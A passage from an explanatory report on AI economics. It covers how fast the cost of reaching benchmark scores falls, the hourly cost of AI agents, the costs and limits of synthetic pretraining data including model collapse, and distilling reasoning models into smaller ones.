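| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score, for models with the best combinations of score and price | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
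| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability, across models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

All three are less precise than they look. Gundlach and colleagues' central estimates are falls of 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a mock AIME and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a software test. The SWE-bench estimate rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all. Zhu's 95% interval runs from a 10% to a 59% fall per year. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

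Zhu's first version reported a faster fall, of 0.73 in logarithms, or about twofold. The November 2026 revision leaves out August, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, because the change of source had produced much of that month's drop. It also withdraws a result on the price of a completed task, which the data could not establish. Zhu had calculated that price by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used, but the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Depending on the method, the result ranged from a fall of 0.58 a year to a rise of 0.79, and none of the estimates could be distinguished from zero. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point cheapest in Epoch AI's study, so they cannot contradict the 13-fold figure.

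Differences in how many tokens models use explain part of the gap between Zhu's rate and the others. In Denain's FrontierMath example, the price per token roughly tripled, but the cost of the result fell by two thirds because the newer model used far fewer tokens. An index of token prices would not show that saving. Token prices can also overstate savings. An earlier Epoch AI study, which looked only at token prices, found that they fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Such figures make reasoning models look cheaper to use than they are, because their tokens may be cheap but they write a great many of them.

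Another part comes from which models customers use, because Zhu's index gives every listing the same weight, including models that hardly anyone uses. For 56 models on one marketplace in 2025, a simpler version of the index fell about 7-fold unweighted and 21-fold when weighted by use. The sample is small and possibly unusual, but it suggests that customers switch to better-value models.

Costs also fall faster for newer capabilities. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for being first, until competitors arrive. Gundlach and colleagues find that costs also fall faster at higher levels of difficulty, by 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The fall isn't always smooth. On FrontierMath, costs changed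 little for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

### Subsidised prices and leaked test questions

Growing subsidies from AI companies can explain perhaps a factor of two or three of the fall in prices, which at 13-fold a year comes to more than 2,000-fold over three years. For subsidies alone to explain the whole fall, prices that once covered costs would now have to cover only about one two-thousandth of them. A constant subsidy wouldn't affect the trend, because a company that always charges half its cost still has to cut that cost tenfold to cut its price tenfold.

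Open-weight models offer a better check because anyone with suitable chips can host them, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost on the mock AIME fell 4.7-fold a year for open models and 11.7-fold for all models. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 4.6 and 5.3. Changing profit margins or subsidies may therefore explain a good part of the fall on the mock AIME but little of it on GPQA Diamond. After allowing for cheaper hardware, a factor of about 1.4 a year, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold annual fall to better models and software.

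Hardware may have contributed more since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips evidently support more agent work per unit of computing power.

Contaminated benchmarks are harder to rule out. If test questions have leaked into the training text of a small, cheap model, it can match an older model's score without matching its ability. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Nine could be tested, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so could other changes. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it shrank the estimated annual fall from 0.51 to 0.34, with a range that includes zero. Two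 other ways of handling errors in the capability scores shrank the estimate by half or more.

The effect on the cost of reaching a score is easier to bound. On the o1 chart, 30 points were worth a factor of ten in inference compute. If leaked questions added 15 points to a cheap model's score, the true saving would be smaller than the apparent one by a factor of

$$10^{15/30}\approx3.2.$$

That would reduce the 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond to about 230-fold. The conversion is crude, since slopes differ between benchmarks and a small model may have a ceiling that no amount of thinking overcomes. Still, contamination would have to be enormous to cancel a fall of that size, though it could easily account for the difference between a fivefold and a tenfold annual rate.

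### Cheaper answers and a dearer record

While the cost of reaching a given score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The record-setting models were larger and also reasoned for longer, so RL accounts for only part of the rise, and the data don't separate the two causes. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

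The price of a given quality of answer can fall while the price of the best available answer rises. Suppose the best answer to some kind of question costs $10 today, and that each year the first price falls tenfold and the second triples. In a year, an answer as good as today's best would cost $1, and the best one available would cost $30.

| Quality of answer | Today | After one year | After two years |
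|---|---|---|---|
| Best available today | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Best available after one year | Not available | $30 | $3 |
| Best available after two years | Not available | Not available | $90 |

The price falls by 99% for a customer who is satisfied with today's quality but rises ninefold for one who always insists on the best. Ord mostly describes the second customer and Denain the first, so much of their disagreement is about which customer matters.

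A third customer has a fixed budget of $10 per question and buys the best that it allows. If the best price rises by a factor $g$ each year and the price of a given quality falls by a factor $d$, then after $t$ years this customer is behind the frontier by

$$\text{lag}=t\,\frac{\ln g}{\ln g+\ln d}.$$

In the example, the customer is about eight months behind the frontier after two years. With the least favourable of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, $g=18$ and $d=5$, the lag is about 15 months. The customer's answers still improve every year, at 68% of the frontier's pace in the first case and 36% in the second.

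Actual benchmark scores show a similar pattern. Among the models with the best combinations of score and price, holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed cut the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond by about half. It made less difference on SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME, where progress was still 81% and 85% as fast. So rising spending accounted for some of the recent progress, but customers on a fixed budget would still have seen most of the improvement in mathematics.

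Falling token prices also ease Ord's other worry, the cost of RL itself, because they make rollouts cheaper. The saving is smaller than the fall in prices, since part of that fall comes from switching to smaller models, which a developer training a frontier model can't do.

### The hourly rate of an agent

Costs are harder to compare for agents because newer agents take on longer tasks. If the tasks get three times longer and cost three times as much, the cost per hour of work hasn't changed. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* therefore divides the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need to do it.

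The figures come from a METR chart that shows how the length of the software tasks an agent can complete with a 50% success rate grows with its budget. At first, each doubling of the budget more than doubles the length. Later the curve flattens, so every agent has a budget at which its cost per hour of task length is lowest. That minimum was 40 cents for Grok 4 and $40 for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. The hourly cost was far higher near the limits of the agents' abilities. It reached $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3, while GPT-5's rose from $13 for 45-minute tasks to $120 for two-hour tasks.

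Agents that could complete longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord considers moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable spending. But the chart covers only a few models, and METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from o1's prices. Ord suspects the true costs are several times lower.

The method probably also overstates the cost near an agent's limit. The budget on METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task, but METR estimates the length it can manage from tasks of many lengths. Suppose an agent does two-hour tasks for $10 and occasionally succeeds at four-hour tasks for $40. Those successes help raise its estimated limit to two hours, but only if the budget is at least $40. Dividing $40 by two hours gives $20 an hour, although two-hour tasks cost $5 an hour.

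An employer can still avoid much of the expense by giving agents the tasks they do cheaply and assigning the tasks they can barely do to people, or saving them for next year's model.

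## What does synthetic data cost, and where does it stop helping?

A developer who wants to keep enlarging pretraining needs more text as well as more chips, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that developers will use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

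In 2022 they had forecast that good text would run short in 2024. They moved the date later because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and scientific papers, and because a model can read the same text several times without much harm. The second reason may be weaker for models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which use only some of their weights for each token. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) says that repetition starts to hurt such models after about two passes through the text, compared with about four for models that use all their weights.

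Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives the same range for the stock and reports that training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, training sets would grow from V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens to 100 trillion in about one year, 300 trillion in a little over two, and 1,000 trillion in about three and a half.

Developers who expect a model to be heavily used have reason to train a smaller one on more text, which brings the date forward. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training on five times the standard amount of text would exhaust the stock by 2027. Progress could continue for a while after that, because developers could train larger models on the same text. This might be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. Images and video might add ten times as many tokens, though nobody knows how much they would improve a model's other abilities. The remaining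 option is to have models write the text.

### Four ways to make text

The simplest way to make synthetic data is to have a model rephrase existing pages. For example, the model might take a sentence about how much electricity California generated in 2019 and how much of it was solar, and write a new sentence with the same figures. Changing the form of the text works better than changing the wording. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a model turn web pages into mathematics problems, tables, lists of frequently asked questions, or tutorials. Models trained on an equal mix of good web pages and any of these four formats did better on tests than models trained on DCLM, a well-filtered web dataset. Most older ways of rephrasing did not beat DCLM.

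Rephrasing can also make pages that a filter would discard useful for training. Models trained only on high-quality pages averaged 11.82 points on the team's tests. The average rose to 12.99 when rewritten low-quality pages replaced half of that text.

In textbook-style generation, a model gets a topic and writes a chapter from its own knowledge. Microsoft's Phi models popularized this approach. According to Tramel, Phi-1 used about 7 billion synthetic tokens in 2023, and Phi-4 used about 400 billion in 2024, or 40% of its training text. Tramel doubts the method can reach trillions of tokens, because someone would have to list everything a model ought to know.

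A third method recombines ideas from different documents. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, by Qin, Dong and colleagues, describes SynthLLM, which extracts the main concepts from many pages, links them in a graph and generates new material from the combinations. SynthLLM might use a page on compound interest and one on population growth to write a problem that requires both concepts.

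In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use software to find pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it. They train a model to write one document of each pair when given the other, then use it to write new companions for documents throughout the collection. They don't tell it what kind of text to produce. Given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines in one attempt and a promotional article comparing the city with New York in another.

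### What a trillion tokens cost

A trillion synthetic tokens cost $200,000 at $0.20 per million tokens and $10 million at $10 per million. If only one document in ten passes the developer's filter, a trillion usable tokens cost $2 million at the lower price and $100 million at the higher one.

Both prices are realistic. In early 2026 Doubleword, a company that sells text generation in bulk, charged $0.30 per million tokens for the output of an open Qwen model with 30 billion weights, and listed GPT-4o at $10 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $15. The stronger GPT-6 Astra costs about $50 per million, or $50 million for a trillion. Rephrasing also requires the model to read the original, for which Doubleword charged $0.07 per million tokens, so rewriting a trillion tokens into a trillion new ones costs $370,000 in total.

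A developer with its own chips can pay less. Niklaus and colleagues compiled figures on the chip time used to generate four public datasets. The last column uses a price of $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, the top of Tramel's range for rental.

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights | 486 billion | 14,700 | $91,000 |
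| SYNTH | Specially trained models | 80 billion | 4,000 | $150,000 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Over $1.2 million |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 400 billion | About 352,000 | $2.6 million |

The cost of FinePhrase, which Niklaus and colleagues made, suggests that some forecasts are too low. Tramel estimates $14,000 to $35,000 per trillion tokens for a generator with 3 billion weights on the same chips. FinePhrase cost at least twice as much per trillion tokens, even though its generator was smaller.

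Training on the new text also costs money. Training a model that uses 49 billion weights per token, as V4-Pro does, on a trillion tokens takes about $3\times10^{23}$ operations. A chip with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 30% of that speed, would need about 270,000 hours, or $800,000 at the same rent. Generating the text at FinePhrase's cost would add about 11% to that bill, while text at $10 per million tokens would cost twelve times as much as the training. Strict filtering raises the cost of generation but not of training. If only one document in ten passes, ten times as much text must be generated, and even at FinePhrase's cost that is slightly more expensive than the training.

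Whether cheap text is good enough depends on how much the size of the generator matters, which several teams have measured.

### One third rephrased, two thirds from the web

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text was an unfiltered web crawl. A Mistral model with 7 billion weights rewrote some pages in clear, encyclopaedic English and others as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics drawn from the crawl. The team compared models trained on each kind of text alone with models trained on mixtures, by their loss on other human text.

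| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased | Same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the training, for large amounts of text |
| Two thirds rephrased | About as good as one third, slightly worse for larger models |
| All rephrased | No faster, and worse for larger models |
| One third textbook | Better after about 20 billion tokens, but less so for larger models |
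| Two thirds textbook | Worse |
| All textbook | Much worse |

Loss curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. Kang and colleagues then extrapolated the curves to unlimited text and model size, and found that a mixture with one third encyclopaedic rewriting had the lowest predicted loss.

Mixtures may work better partly because no single source covers every word. Synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the crawl, and words that were common in the tests but rare in training raised the loss. Vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation, because the crawl's word frequencies were the closest to those of the tests and it still did worse than the mixtures.

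The five- to tenfold speed-up leaves out the compute used to write the synthetic text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, count it as

$$C=6ND+4N_rRD,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model in training, $D$ the number of tokens it trains on, $R$ the share of those tokens that a model has rewritten, and $N_r$ the number of weights in the rewriter. The second term covers reading each original token and writing its replacement. When a rewriter with 7 billion weights supplies a third of the text for a model with 1 billion, each token of the mixture takes about 2.6 times as much compute as a token of web text. The saving then shrinks to between twofold and fourfold. For a model that uses 49 billion weights per token, the same rewriting would add only 3% to the compute, and nearly all of any speed-up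 would remain.

An unfiltered crawl is also easy to improve on, so simply removing bad pages might have produced some of the same gain that Kang and colleagues measured. When Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues repeated part of their own work with pages from DCLM, rewriting still helped, but by less.

### How large must the generator be?

Kang and colleagues tested whether better generators produce better training text by having Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights rewrite the same pages. Text from the 8-billion-weight model was consistently better than text from the smallest. Text from the largest was no better than text from the 8-billion-weight model, and its encyclopaedic rewriting was consistently worse. All the models trained on this text had 1 billion weights, and their training covered only 5 billion tokens.

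Niklaus and colleagues found an even lower threshold, using Gemma 3 models as generators and larger models as students. A student with 6.2 billion weights scored an average of 14.39 when trained on text from a generator with 270 million weights, 16.85 with 1 billion, 17.06 with 12 billion and 16.69 with 27 billion. Repeated runs varied by up to about half a point, so the differences among the three larger generators mean little.

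This makes sense for rephrasing, because the source text already contains the facts and the generator only has to rearrange them. Harder instructions need a stronger model. In one older method, the generator plans before it rewrites, and a model with 4 billion weights did this better than one with 1 billion. A model writing textbook chapters has no source text to supply the facts, so we can infer little from these results about how large a generator that task needs.

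### How much of the text should be synthetic?

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models to find the best proportion of synthetic data in the training mixture. For text rewritten in an encyclopaedic style, it was about 30% at every size they tried. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% towards 30% as the models and training sets grew. For synthetic textbooks, it started below 5% and rose. These figures are rough because the search tested no proportions between 20% and 50%.

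Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text. Much of the disagreement between the two teams probably comes from their use of different tests. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts varied human writing, while Niklaus and colleagues mostly gave it questions to answer, which look more like the synthetic formats.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues found both patterns in a single set of models. For predicting general text, the best share of rewritten pages rose from under 10% to 32% as the computing budget grew from $3\times10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ operations. The best share approached 77% for answering questions and reached 100% for mathematics and code. The human text came from educational web pages with little code, and the rewriter had learned from better mathematics and code than those pages contain.

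Published figures for real training sets are similar. According to Tramel, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset are synthetic, or 30%, and Qwen3's training data includes trillions of synthetic tokens. These figures and Phi-4's 40% are from 2024 and 2025. There is less public evidence about newer models. Epoch AI could say only that many people believe the leading ones use synthetic data heavily.

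### Do larger models still benefit?

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, predict that paraphrasing stops helping as models grow. They start from a fixed collection of $D$ tokens and add $r$ paraphrased tokens for each original one. The whole is then worth as much as

$$D_{\text{eff}}=D\left[1+R^*\left(1-e^{-r/R^*}\right)\right]$$

tokens of fresh human text. The first paraphrases are worth nearly as much as new text. Later ones are worth less, and the total can never exceed $D(1+R^*)$.

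$R^*$ falls as the model gets larger. With their fitted constants and 20 tokens of human text per weight, it is about 0.7 for a model with 600 million weights and about 0.03 for one with 7 billion. Unlimited paraphrasing would therefore have the same effect as 70% more text for the small model and 3% more for the large one. But the largest model they trained had 600 million weights, so the figures for the 7-billion-weight model are extrapolations.

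Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues tested a much larger model, with 22 billion weights. They measured its loss in bits per byte of test text, where lower is better. Its average loss over 16 sources was 0.983 after training on a mixture with 32% rewritten text and 1.061 after training on web pages alone. About a third of that improvement came from one source, a collection of code in many programming languages. On Wikipedia, the loss fell only from 0.726 to 0.716. So the rewriting model added information of its own that the web pages lacked, as well as presenting the pages in a more useful form.

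The 22-billion-weight model also beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. On average, the rewriter remained slightly ahead, at 0.972. A model can evidently surpass the one that generated part of its training text, at least when it is also trained on plenty of human text.

None of this refutes the prediction for developers who have run out of text, because the 22-billion-weight run had more web pages than it needed. A second experiment comes closer. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of web text and gave each model a rewriter of the same size, trained on the same tokens. The only outside help was 7 million tokens of text rewritten by a stronger model, used to teach the rewriter to follow instructions.

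Models trained on the web pages alone began to get worse once the compute budget exceeded about three passes through the text. Adding rewritten text lowered the loss at every model size tested. For models with 3 billion weights, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with a budget of three passes to 71% with a budget of 24. Models of that size can therefore still learn from rewritten versions of text they have already trained on. Whether the same is true of models with 7 billion weights or more, trained on a fixed collection, is not yet known.

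### Where new documents level off

SynthLLM and Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining go further than rephrasing, since their documents contain combinations that appear in no single source. Qin, Dong and colleagues gave mathematics text from SynthLLM to models that had already been through pretraining. The loss followed

$$L(D)=\frac{B}{D_l+D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $D$ is the number of synthetic tokens, $D_l$ stands for what the model had already learned that was relevant, $E$ is the loss that no amount of this text would remove, and $B$ and $\beta$ are constants. The gains began to fade at around 300 billion tokens. A model with 8 billion weights reached its best performance at about 1 trillion tokens, while one with 3 billion needed 4 trillion. The larger model learned more from each token and so exhausted the material sooner.

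This method takes far more compute than rephrasing with a small model. According to Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, the SynthLLM generator had 123 billion weights. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes about $2.5\times10^{23}$ operations, five times as many as training the 8-billion-weight model on those tokens. The results also cover only mathematics.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model could improve without help from a stronger one. They trained three versions of a model with 3 billion weights, each on a total of 200 billion tokens. The baseline trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text 20 times. The bootstrapped version trained on that text 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens. The third version, which the team called the oracle, trained on 200 billion tokens of human text without repeats.

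Average accuracy on six sets of questions was 47.7% for the baseline, 50.0% for the bootstrapped version and 53.2% for the oracle. The synthetic text gave 42% of the gain from 20 times as much human text. With 50 billion tokens of human text and a trillion training tokens, synthetic text gave 48% of that gain for a model with 3 billion weights and 58% for one with 6 billion.

The two larger comparisons are less certain because the gains were only 0.8 and 1.3 points, and nearly half of the second came from one set of questions. The team also had only 482 billion unique tokens for the oracle. All three comparisons match the number of training tokens but leave out the compute used to generate the synthetic ones. By the formula for rewriting, that compute would have added 8% to 25%.

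A model can learn from text that contains no new information, partly because language models learn facts in a particular direction. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". A document that states the fact the other way round fills that gap. Text generated from related documents may similarly spell out connections that a model misses when it trains on one document at a time.

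### Model collapse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* that models trained on the output of earlier models would get steadily worse, a process they called model collapse. Sampling alone can cause part of the damage, even if no model makes a mistake.

Take a collection of 100 documents. Fifty are about football, and each of the other fifty covers a rare subject of its own. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, choosing the subject of each at random. The chance that a particular rare subject never comes up is

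$$0.99^{100}\approx37\%,$$

so only about 32 of the fifty survive. If the next model trains on the new documents alone, it has never seen the 18 missing subjects and cannot bring them back. After the second round about 24 of the original fifty are left, and after the tenth about 8. The survivors have become more common, so the collection is still full but much less varied.

Real models also make mistakes, which later models learn. In the *Nature* experiments, however, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation only on synthetic text and did not check its quality, according to Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*. AI companies, by contrast, usually keep human text in the mixture and filter the synthetic text.

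Keeping the original documents changes the example completely. Suppose each round adds 100 new documents to the collection and removes none. No subject can disappear, and the proportions also drift much less. A new batch makes up half of the collection in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. The squared error that it adds shrinks with the square of its share, so the total over any number of rounds stays below

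$$\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\dots\approx0.64$$

times the squared error of a single batch. When each batch replaces the last, every round adds roughly the full error, and ten rounds add about ten times as much.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that keeping real data alongside synthetic data prevents collapse. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which Gerstgrasser co-wrote, tested this on two statistical problems and on fine-tuning language models. Replacing the data each time led to collapse in all three. Training on all the real and synthetic data as it accumulated kept the models stable, even though the share of real data fell towards zero.

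In a third arrangement, the collection kept growing but each generation trained on a sample of fixed size, and performance declined slowly. In the example, a sample of 100 documents taken after nine rounds would contain only about ten of the originals, so most rare subjects would again be at risk. A developer whose stock of text grows faster than its training budget would face this slower decline unless it favoured human documents when sampling.

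It would also need to know which documents those are. Model-written pages now appear throughout the web, so Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues limited their human text to pages archived before 2023 to include fewer of them. Villalobos told Transformer that the filters companies already use against spam should also remove low-quality AI text. Those filters are less likely to catch well-written text that is wrong.

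Earlier work suggested that even 1% synthetic text could cause model collapse. Kang and colleagues point out that this evidence came from a model with 124 million weights trained on children's stories. They saw no collapse with rephrased text, though models trained on textbook-style text had high loss, which resembled the predictions. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so their results don't show what would happen over several rounds.

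### Sameness, errors and missing facts

A generator can make its text too uniform even in a single round. Niklaus and colleagues compared two small models that turned web pages into mathematics problems. In a sample of 1,000, Qwen3 always produced a problem and a solution, as instructed, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution. Yet SmolLM2's text trained better models. One likely reason is that Qwen3's text was repetitive. In a sample of 10,000 of its outputs, 7,619 began with the same word, "Problem:". Filtering only for whether outputs followed the instructions would have favored the less useful text.

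More tokens of the same kind soon stop helping, however cheap they become. Tramel reports that Kimi K2's developers found that training once on each of ten different rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one. Gains from training on text rephrased by a single method level off sooner than gains from text rephrased by several.

Errors are harder to remove. Yang and colleagues used automated fact-checking on their synthetic documents and on real web documents. They found factual errors in 1.8% of the real documents, 15.1% of the synthetic documents from their smallest experiment and 6.5% of those from their largest. The generator made fewer errors with more weights and more text, but its error rate was still more than three times that of the real documents.

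Suppose a filter rejects 90% of the documents with errors and 10% of the sound ones. If 6.5% of documents contain an error before filtering, about 0.8% of the accepted ones still will. At 830 tokens per document, the average in Yang and colleagues' collection, a trillion accepted tokens would include more than nine million flawed documents. If the filter is a model that learned from the same text as the generator, many of these errors will be ones that both models share. Shared errors tend to repeat the same false claims, which makes them more harmful than the same number of random errors.

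A second kind of check can catch errors that both models share. Software can run a generated program, or translate it from Python to C++ and test whether the two versions give the same results. Tramel describes an NVIDIA collection of 340 billion tokens of synthetic code that includes such translations. Similarly, a checker can compare facts in generated text with the document the text was based on, but this won't catch errors in the document itself.

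Facts that nobody has written down require new observations. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which could not have been trained without databases of structures that scientists had determined by experiment. A language model could have rephrased every biology textbook without producing those measurements. Their cost depends on laboratories, equipment and skilled people, and falls much more slowly than the price of a token.

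## Can gains paid for by the question be moved into the model?

Synthetic data can also store the results of reasoning that takes a lot of compute. The developer has a model attempt many problems, using far more compute on each than a customer would, and uses a verifier to discard the failures. The model then trains on the remaining reasoning traces, which are saved chains of thought with their answers. This makes it more likely to find such solutions at the first attempt. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model and harder problems.

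This loop connects the three methods. Inference-time scaling finds the solutions, the saved solutions are synthetic data, and RL runs the same cycle in much smaller steps.

### From 64 attempts to one

Suppose a model needs 64 attempts to solve a typical problem in some field, and each attempt takes 2,000 tokens at $10 per million. Each solution costs $1.28. If training lets the model solve such a problem in one attempt, the cost falls to 2 cents, which saves $1.26 on every later problem.

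To produce the training data, the developer makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 practice problems, for $128,000. Keeping one solution per problem gives 200 million tokens. A model that uses 49 billion weights per token can train on them three times for about $500, at the chip speed and rent assumed for synthetic data. The investment pays for itself after

$$\frac{\$128{,}500}{\$1.26}\approx 102{,}000\text{ questions}.$$

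A laboratory with a billion such questions a day would break even in nine seconds, and one with a thousand a day would take a little over three months. The break-even point is only slightly above the number of practice problems because nearly all the money goes on the search.

In practice, if each attempt has a 1 in 64 chance of success, all 64 attempts would fail on more than a third of the problems. Training may also achieve less, and if it only halves the number of attempts needed, the break-even point rises to about 201,000 questions.

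However, the calculation leaves out an important benefit of moving the gains into the model. Sixty-four attempts help a customer only if something can pick out the right one. A model that usually succeeds at the first attempt can be useful even where no verifier exists, as long as the developer had one for similar practice problems.

### Copying a reasoning model

The traces can also train a different model. In January 2025, DeepSeek used 800,000 samples from R1 to train Qwen and Llama models by imitation alone. It also trained one of the same base models, with 32 billion weights, by direct RL for more than 10,000 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the imitation-trained version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and the RL version scored 47.0%. The imitation-trained version also led by 17 points on a programming test.

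Other comparisons are closer. *Scale or Reason* (2025) reports that Mistral's model with 24 billion weights averaged 60.71 after distillation and 58.91 after RL alone. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results on the same 32-billion-weight base that DeepSeek had used. A strong RL recipe averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests, against 91.4% for distillation from R1 and 85.1% for a weaker RL recipe. These tests left little room for higher scores, but they suggest that part of distillation's large lead in DeepSeek's experiment came from the RL method it was compared with.

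Copying lowers the running cost only if the student needs less computation than the original model. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student needs almost as much arithmetic per token as R1, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. The 7-billion-weight student needs about a fifth as much, but it scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. Both students still write out long chains of thought.

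### A score for every token

A student that trains only on its teacher's solutions rarely sees the mistakes it will make itself. After one early slip, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempts. The teacher then reads each attempt, and software compares the two models' probabilities for every token:

$$A_t=\log p_{\text{teacher}}(t)-\log p_{\text{student}}(t).$$

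A strongly negative score means the teacher would hardly ever have written that token there, and training makes the student less likely to write it.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a student model that treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it. Because each token is scored, an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 scores, where ordinary RL would give a single pass or fail.

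On-policy distillation can take much less compute than RL or ordinary distillation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving a model with 8 billion weights that initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a similar model from 60% to 70%. It estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the teacher's solutions already existed. The estimate relies on extending a trend from 400,000 training problems to 2 million.

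None of these figures includes the compute used to make the teacher, which can far exceed the compute used to copy it. In another experiment, the lab put a base model through 70 steps of RL, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute overall. The lab's explanation is that RL spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, which takes little compute to copy once found. The search still has to be done once, so copying saves compute only when several models share the result, as in Fu and colleagues' method for transferring RL between models.

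Two refinements further reduce the computation needed for copying. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai) calculates the teacher's probabilities in advance and stores them, which makes training four times faster. A model with 8 billion weights reached 69.9% on AIME 2024 in 30 GPU-hours. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reuses attempts that the teacher wrote during its own RL. Students trained on these attempts scored 0.37 points lower in mathematics and 0.89 points higher in coding than students trained on fresh solutions. In one setting, this avoided generating 58.3 million tokens, which would have cost $583 at $10 per million, so the method would save substantial money only on much larger datasets.

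By 2026 developers were also using on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models into one, as DeepSeek did for V4. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teachers. The Chinese model GLM-5 learned from an earlier version of itself to recover skills that later training had damaged.

### What remains a running cost

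Training can more easily remove the need for the 63 failed attempts than the need for the intermediate steps in the successful one. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation needs tokens for its intermediate results. R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 with its chain of thought and 40.1% without it, although its developers had trained it to answer both ways.

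Smaller student models also learn less from the same training data. Trained on the same 800,000 samples, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. Size was not the only factor, since a distilled Llama model with 70 billion weights scored only 70.0%.

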